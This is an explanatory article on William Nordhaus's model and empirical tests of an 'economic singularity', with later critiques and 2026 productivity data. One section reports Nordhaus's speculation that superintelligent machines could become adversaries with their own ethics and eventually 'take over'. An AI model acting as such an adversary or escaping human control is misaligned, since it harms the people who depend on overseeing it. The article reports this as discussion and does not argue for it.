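Together these studies left the puzzle of why American productivity growth had not accelerated even though computing had become trillions of times cheaper. In the computing paper, Nordhaus explained part of this by pointing out that the effect of an improvement depends on how much of the economy it affects. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If capital earns a third of national income and all of this equipment had improved by 45% a year, it would have added about 0.015 percentage points to growth in 1945 and 0.34 points in 2000. This calculation is rough, but it shows how very rapid improvement in a small sector can have little effect on overall growth. Nordhaus added that as computing became cheaper, people probably used it for less and less valuable things.

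Some computer scientists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, extended the trend in computing power to the point where machines would match and then surpass the human brain. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Nordhaus built an economic model of this idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he drafted in 2015, revised in 2017 and published in an economics journal in 2021. He pointed out that cheap computing alone does not necessarily affect overall growth, because people cannot eat electronic output and production still needs labor, energy and materials. The effect depends on whether information can replace other goods and inputs.

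### Elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily people substitute one thing for another. For small changes, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use the two things, divided by the percentage change in their relative price.

A hypothetical household buys ten cups of coffee and ten cups of tea a week, at $1 each. The price of coffee then falls to 50 cents, and the household still buys ten cups of tea.

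- If it now buys 12 cups of coffee, it spends $6 on coffee and $10 on tea. Coffee's share of the budget has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. The elasticity is about 0.26.
- If it buys 20 cups, it spends $10 on each, as before. The elasticity is 1.
- If it buys 40 cups, it spends $20 on coffee, and coffee's share has risen to 67%. The elasticity is 2.

When something becomes cheaper, its share of spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it, and a larger share goes to whatever has stayed expensive. The cost disease occurs when the elasticity is below 1.

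Light seems to have followed the second path. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a later study of the United Kingdom, found that by 2000 a unit of light cost less than one three-thousandth as much as in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore at most slightly more than doubled, while income per person rose 15-fold, so lighting took up a much smaller share of the budget. Because income changed along with prices, these figures do not give a clean estimate of an elasticity, but they show that the use of something can grow enormously without it coming to dominate the economy.

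Nordhaus first applied the idea to consumers. If they can easily replace other goods with information, their spending shifts toward the industries with the fastest progress, and overall growth rises. He called this "Baumol's cost euphoria", the opposite of the cost disease. But once people spend nearly everything on information, consumption can grow only as fast as the information industry's productivity. For growth to keep accelerating without limit, the substitution has to happen in production.

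### The growth model

Nordhaus modified Solow's model so that all technical progress makes capital more effective:

Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A is the productivity of capital, which here means information capital, such as computers and software. Nordhaus put everything else, including energy and natural resources, under labor, so L stands for all the inputs that are hard to increase. People save a constant fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year:

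yearly change in K = sY − δK

The growth of output is then a weighted average:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital AK rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals the capital share. If A grows at a constant rate h as computing improves, and labor grows at a slower rate n, effective capital becomes increasingly plentiful relative to labor. The effect on α, and therefore on growth, depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

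If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labor becomes the bottleneck. Computing is almost free, but more of it can do only so much without people and materials, so α falls toward zero. Growth falls toward n, so output per person eventually stops rising even if computing keeps improving.

**Elasticity equal to 1.** The capital share stays constant. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, and putting this into the weighted average gives

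growth of Y = n + h × α / (1 − α)

With constant labor, a capital share of one third and A growing at 10% a year, output grows at 10 × (1/3) / (2/3) = 5% a year. This is very fast by historical standards, but steady. Each doubling of effective capital raises output by only about 26%, so extra saving cannot make growth keep accelerating.

**Elasticity above 1.** Capital can increasingly do without labor, and α rises toward 1. Output then becomes nearly proportional to effective capital, Y ≈ c × A × K, where c is a constant. Dividing the equation for capital by K gives

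growth of K = s × c × A − δ

and adding the growth of A gives

growth of Y = h + s × c × A − δ

The growth rate depends on A, which keeps rising. Each machine produces more every year, people save a fixed fraction of this output to build more machines, and the new machines are even more productive. If h is 10%, the middle term doubles about every seven years. Once it adds 5 percentage points to growth, it will add 10 points seven years later, 20 after fourteen years and 40 after twenty-one.

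Both conditions are necessary. With an elasticity above 1 and no progress in A, growth could continue indefinitely but would settle at a constant rate. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, noted the odd result that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes entirely from saving and the growing role of capital.

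Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to rise at about the usual pace. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs probably cannot both be right.

### The simulation and what happens to wages

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a numerical example to check that it was not a mistake, or something that would matter only in thousands of years. He held labor constant, let A grow by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth rises gradually for decades, then "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Nordhaus dated the economic singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which happens in the simulation when capital receives about 80% of all income. If effective capital grows more slowly, growth still explodes, but much later.

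Wages do not collapse. In the simulation they grow by 200% a year by year 80, although labor's share of income is heading toward zero. The reason lies in the production function. If the elasticity σ is constant and workers are paid what they add to output, wages rise in proportion to

(Y / L)^(1/σ)

With σ = 1.25, the exponent is 0.8. When output per worker has risen 1,000-fold, wages have risen 1,000^0.8, or about 250-fold, so labor's share of national income has fallen to about a quarter of its original level, for example from two thirds to 17%. Nordhaus compared wages to crumbs from an enormously growing cake.

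This comforting result assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which computers are a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but only an imperfect one for skilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computing, while skilled wages soar. His historical example was the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Businesses paid them well until adding machines ended the demand for them. John D. Rockefeller was one of the best. Computers could instead replace doctors and professors first. Skilled workers would then move into unskilled jobs, and wages would become more equal.

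Someone would still own the machines. Total income equals total output, so average income rises as fast as the economy. Who receives that income depends on taxes, inheritance and politics, which the model does not include.

One objection is that growth of this kind must run into physical limits, because every machine needs energy and materials. Nordhaus answered that the amount needed per unit of output can fall very quickly. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second. A modern desktop uses about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, an improvement by a factor of roughly ten trillion. His argument works well for computation, because no one has come close to a minimum size for it. It is less convincing for food, housing and transport. If these cannot shrink in the same way, they belong with labor among the scarce inputs, and the elasticity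 has to be above 1 for them too.

### A different route: ideas that produce ideas

Economists already knew another way for growth to explode. In theories like Romer's, new knowledge comes from research, and existing knowledge makes research more productive. Nordhaus described a simple version, in which

growth of A = constant × A^(β−1) × L^β

Here A is the stock of knowledge, which raises the productivity of labor. The exponent β is the percentage by which the output of new ideas rises when research resources rise by 1%. If β is above 1, knowledge grows faster as the stock increases. With β = 1.5, for instance, the growth rate doubles every time A quadruples. This case is mathematically more extreme than Nordhaus's own model, because output becomes infinite at a particular date, whereas in his model the growth rate has no upper limit but is finite at every date. If β is below 1, growth fades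 away unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Few economists took the explosive case seriously. It requires that research never have diminishing returns, and productivity growth had shown no sign of the acceleration it predicts. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen severalfold without any increase in the growth rate.

Substitution in production raises the capital share as growth accelerates, while an explosion of ideas could in principle leave it unchanged. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines improve the design of machines, is closer to an explosion of ideas. Nordhaus's model includes no research, and A improves by 10% a year regardless of how many computers the economy has. If AI also sped up the improvement of AI, and the elasticity were above 1, the explosion would come sooner than in his simulation.

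## Testing whether an economic singularity is near

Nordhaus's growth model makes predictions that anyone can check against national statistics. If information capital were moving the economy toward a singularity, productivity growth would be speeding up and capital's share of income would be rising. In his 2015 draft, Nordhaus turned these predictions into seven tests and applied them to the United States. He hoped others would keep "a running scoreboard" as new data came in.

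### The seven tests of 2015

One test examined whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods that became cheaper fastest. Nordhaus used data on up to 89 categories of spending, going back to 1929. Over the whole period, that share fell slightly. Between 1990 and 2013 it rose, but too little to rule out chance. The other six tests concerned production.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
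|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts toward goods with fast-falling prices | Shifted slightly away, 1929–2012 | Failed |
| Total factor productivity | Growth accelerates | Grew 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, slightly slower after 1990 | Failed |
| Capital share | Rises toward 100% | Rose almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Failed |
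| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Fell 1.2% a year in the 1990s, 0.2% in 2000–12 | Failed |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Passed |
| Real wages | Growth accelerates | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Failed |

(Information capital here means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property such as software and research.)

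For the two tests that passed, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. The capital share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so

(80 − 40) / 0.47 ≈ 85 years

That gives a date of about 2100, which Nordhaus put at plus or minus 20 years. This margin looks too narrow, because the capital share rose by only about 0.2 points a year when measured from 1990 instead of 2000. At that pace, the same 40-point rise would take 200 years. Nordhaus also suspected that the recent rise was overstated, because the figures count housing income and some of the earnings of the self-employed as capital income.

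Information capital's share of the capital stock grew by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012. At that rate, it would take nearly 140 years to rise from 10% to 80%. Nordhaus gave the figure as "> 100 years". Most of the increase came before 1990. After that, computers and other information-processing equipment became a smaller part of the capital stock, which surprised him.

### How the tests changed

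In the January 2017 revision, Nordhaus kept six tests, all on the production side, because he had concluded that consumer demand alone could not make growth accelerate without limit. He replaced the tests of capital-goods prices and wages with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which his model requires to be above 1, and a check for growth that might be missing from the statistics.

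Earlier estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus estimated it from American business data. Assuming that technology improves capital and labor evenly, he got 1.08 for 1948–2014, just high enough for a singularity. Assuming that it steadily improves one more than the other, he got 0.66. The answer depends on an assumption about technology that is hard to check, and he marked the test "ambiguous". For information-processing equipment alone, he found an elasticity of 1.57 over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 after 2000. If the lower figure is right, better computers will matter less and less to overall growth.

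The article came out in 2021. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that reruns some of the tests, lists the same six tests for the published version. Nordhaus had called his conclusion tentative in 2015 and left the word out in 2017. He restored it in the article's introduction, which a finance blog reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). His "tentative conclusion" there was that the singularity was not near, and he wrote that the tests could provide "early warning signs" of it.

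### Could the statistics be hiding it?

Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued in 2015 that productivity was booming but that statisticians had no good way to measure what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus took the argument seriously because his history of light had shown how large such errors can be. He answered that businesses bought 77% of information technology. If an airline's software is better than the statistics record, the airline can carry more passengers with the same measured inputs, and the gain appears in its productivity. Only gains from consumer purchases can be missed entirely, and those purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP.

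Nordhaus then supposed that statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound. He concluded that they would understate overall growth by 0.025% a year. His own figures give ten times as much:

2.5% × 10% = 0.25%

Nordhaus repeated the mistake in the 2017 revision. A quarter of a point is a lot when measured total factor productivity is growing by 1% a year, as it was in 2000–14. But the error is constant, and it would have to keep growing to hide an acceleration.

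A second calculation in the 2015 draft seems wrong. Nordhaus assumed that each of 245 million adults spent half an hour a day online for personal reasons, and that an hour online was worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. He put the total at about $135 billion a year. But 245 million × 0.5 × 365 × $9 is about $400 billion, or roughly 2% of GDP. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, this adds about 0.1 points a year to growth, rather than the 0.04 he gave. He left the calculation out of the revision.

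The mismeasurement test he added in 2017 is more convincing, because it needs no guess about the size of the error. If information technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, productivity growth should be accelerating in the industries that use it. Nordhaus found no general acceleration in detailed industry data for 1987–2014. Productivity grew fastest in computers and electronics, at 7.6% a year, followed by air transportation at 2.7%. Even in computers and electronics, growth slowed from 11% a year before 2000 to 4.5% after. The test works best for industries whose output is easy to measure, such as steel or corn, and could miss gains in health care or finance.

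### Superintelligent adversaries and the end of labor income

Nordhaus did not assume that a singularity would be good for people. In the 2015 draft, he wrote that the military, commercial and political adversaries of whoever built superintelligent machines would eventually have them too, as had happened with machine guns and nuclear weapons. He added that the machines themselves might become adversaries. He expected them to develop their own ethics and laws much faster than people had, and he worried about "whether their sense of justice will resemble our own". He thought people would need a team to protect them from the machines, so at least one human occupation would survive.

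In 2017 Nordhaus replaced the passage on justice with a shorter one about arms races. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Nordhaus called it "super-naïve" to rely on these laws, because a single unethical designer could leave them out. His growth model includes none of this, and output explodes in the same way regardless of who controls the machines.

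Nordhaus thought warfare had gone further than any other part of the economy outside computing in replacing people with information technology. Armies don't want to risk lives, and the side with the better weapons may win everything. His examples included an armed South Korean robot built to replace sentries on the border with North Korea. But pay had become a slightly larger share of US defense output over the previous two decades, so even the military showed no sign of a singularity.

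An early reader objected that AI was just another labor-saving technology, like steam or electricity. Nordhaus answered that earlier machines multiplied human work, while superintelligence would replace the intelligence behind it. For example, cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but a drone has no pilot. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had described a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones for people. Nordhaus thought people would lose that race once machines did the automating.

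John Maynard Keynes had looked forward to the "euthanasia of the rentier", a time when capital would be so plentiful that merely owning it earned nothing. Nordhaus's singularity leads to the opposite, which he called "the euthanasia of the laboring classes". Workers are well paid, but almost all income goes to the owners of capital. He wondered whether these owners would be the people who design the machines, rich people who subvert institutions, or those who control the machines "before they take over". He thought this was far off and that there would be time to prepare.

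He also wrote that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This does not fit his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and so earns a rising return. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats rising interest rates as a sign of approaching explosive growth.

### Objections to the tests

Robin Hanson read the results as a clear failure for the model. In *Failed Singularity Model* he counted four of the six production-side predictions as rejected, and noted that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He also thought the paper set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fit the data better. As his question suggests, the tests don't rule out every kind of singularity. They are evidence against one that comes from accumulating information capital, but weaker evidence against one that starts in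 research, where growth could accelerate without a rising capital share.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity and put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%. The commenter also noted that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technology. Others compared his work with David Roodman's, which projects the long historical acceleration of world output and assumes much less about its causes. The long record makes a future acceleration look more likely, while the recent decades Nordhaus used were unusually slow.

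Another objection is that Nordhaus used a straight-line projection for a process that is supposed to accelerate. Raising the capital share from 40% to 80% requires a sixfold rise in the ratio of capital income to labor income. In 2015 that ratio was growing by about 2% a year, which would take about 90 years, so the straight line is a fair guide if nothing changes. But in his model the ratio grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth of effective capital per worker, which is one fifth of that growth when the elasticity σ is 1.25. With computing improving by 10% a year and the capital stock growing by 5%, the ratio grows by 3% a year and the sixfold rise takes about 60 years. Once the capital stock grows by 20% a year, the ratio grows by 6% and a sixfold rise takes about 30 years. A singularity could therefore arrive decades before the straight-line date, even if the early data looked the same.

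The capital-share test also uses the wrong kind of capital. In the model, capital means only information capital, but the data cover all capital, including houses and oil wells. Information capital was about a tenth of the total stock in 2012. If it earned the same return as the rest, it received about 4% of national income, far below 80%. The true share was probably higher, because computers wear out quickly and have to earn more. The overall capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computing, and Nordhaus admitted that nobody understood the recent rise well.

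The test on capital per unit of output may not work at all. In the model's final phase, output is nearly proportional to effective capital, so the ratio of capital to output levels off. Without an adjustment for quality, the ratio falls because each machine produces more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test out for a similar reason. The test's failure in 2015 is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

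Finally, economic statistics may change long after the technology does. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that if AI speeds up some steps of a job, the others remain bottlenecks until firms reorganize the work. Measured productivity can even fall at first, because companies put effort into training and new procedures that the statistics don't count as output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. If it applies to AI, Nordhaus's warning signs could appear late.

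Nordhaus's tests have the advantage of measuring how much a technology matters to the economy, which projections of computing speed leave out. Computing had already become trillions of times cheaper without accelerating overall growth. Nordhaus also said in advance which figures would change his mind, and he chose figures that governments already publish.

### The scoreboard in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests and added other indicators, for a total of twelve. These were the readings on 1 July 2026 for the tests it kept:

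| Nordhaus's test | Measure | Evidence for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Productivity | Growth of output per hour worked | Neutral |
| Capital share | Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Information capital | Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Information capital | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
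| Information capital | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |

The two tests that passed in 2015 still pass, and productivity still fails. The lab calls the evidence "strong" when a measure's actual figure is higher than 95% of simulations in which its trend went flat in 2010. This is a weaker standard than "strong" suggests, because a measure can pass by continuing to rise at its old pace. The capital share has done that, and the lab reports no break in its trend.

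Among the added indicators, output growth was near its historical average, while interest rates and electricity generation gave mild evidence of transformation. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, wrote in an earlier version that the macroeconomic data still showed little sign of rapid automation. The lab does not track wages.

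Economists disagree about whether productivity growth sped up in 2025. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that it had roughly doubled to about 2.7%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. It also cited an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data center adds to output even if the AI it runs never raises productivity. Even 2.7% would be far below the 20% that Nordhaus used to define a singularity.

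The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline forecast in February 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warned that if the gain does not come, policies that slow growth, such as trade barriers, will cost much more than expected.

The mismeasurement question has also returned. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimated that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. Standard accounts spread this activity across many industries. Nordhaus's airline argument still applies to the AI services that businesses buy. If those services are that much better, the firms using them should become more productive.

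Investment offers a more forward-looking test than any of Nordhaus's. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. They calculated that investment on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending shows what the firms expect, and they could be wrong.

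### Newer models of explosive growth

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nordhaus's estimate that a singularity is a century or more away, but also cites work suggesting it could come sooner. In one of these studies, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave even odds that AI would cause explosive growth by 2100.

Some newer theory supports Nordhaus's main condition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that accumulating capital can sustain growth by itself only if capital substitutes easily for labor. AI could make this possible because the number of computers per person, unlike the number of brains, can increase. The paper adds that output cannot become infinite, and that electricity supply and limits on chip size could slow the acceleration.

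*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) disputes the condition. Nordhaus assumed that capital improves at a fixed rate; here it improves because production generates data, and data make machines better at each task. Machines can eventually replace workers completely within a task, even if the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. Once machines do nearly everything, output is roughly Y = c × A × K, as in Nordhaus's model, but now A = Y^ω, where ω measures how much data help. Solving for output gives

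Y = (c × K)^(1/(1−ω))

for ω below 1. With ω = 0.1, doubling output improves capital by only 7%, but doubling capital still more than doubles output. Saving then produces growth that accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date. If this model is right, the elasticity between capital and labor could stay below 1 for a long time before an explosion, and Nordhaus's elasticity test would give no warning.

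*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that does AI research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether research capacity grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run, the slower of two processes determines how fast that capacity grows. One is the growth of effective computing power, and the other is the shrinking of the set of research tasks that only people can do. None of Nordhaus's six tests measures how much research still depends on people.
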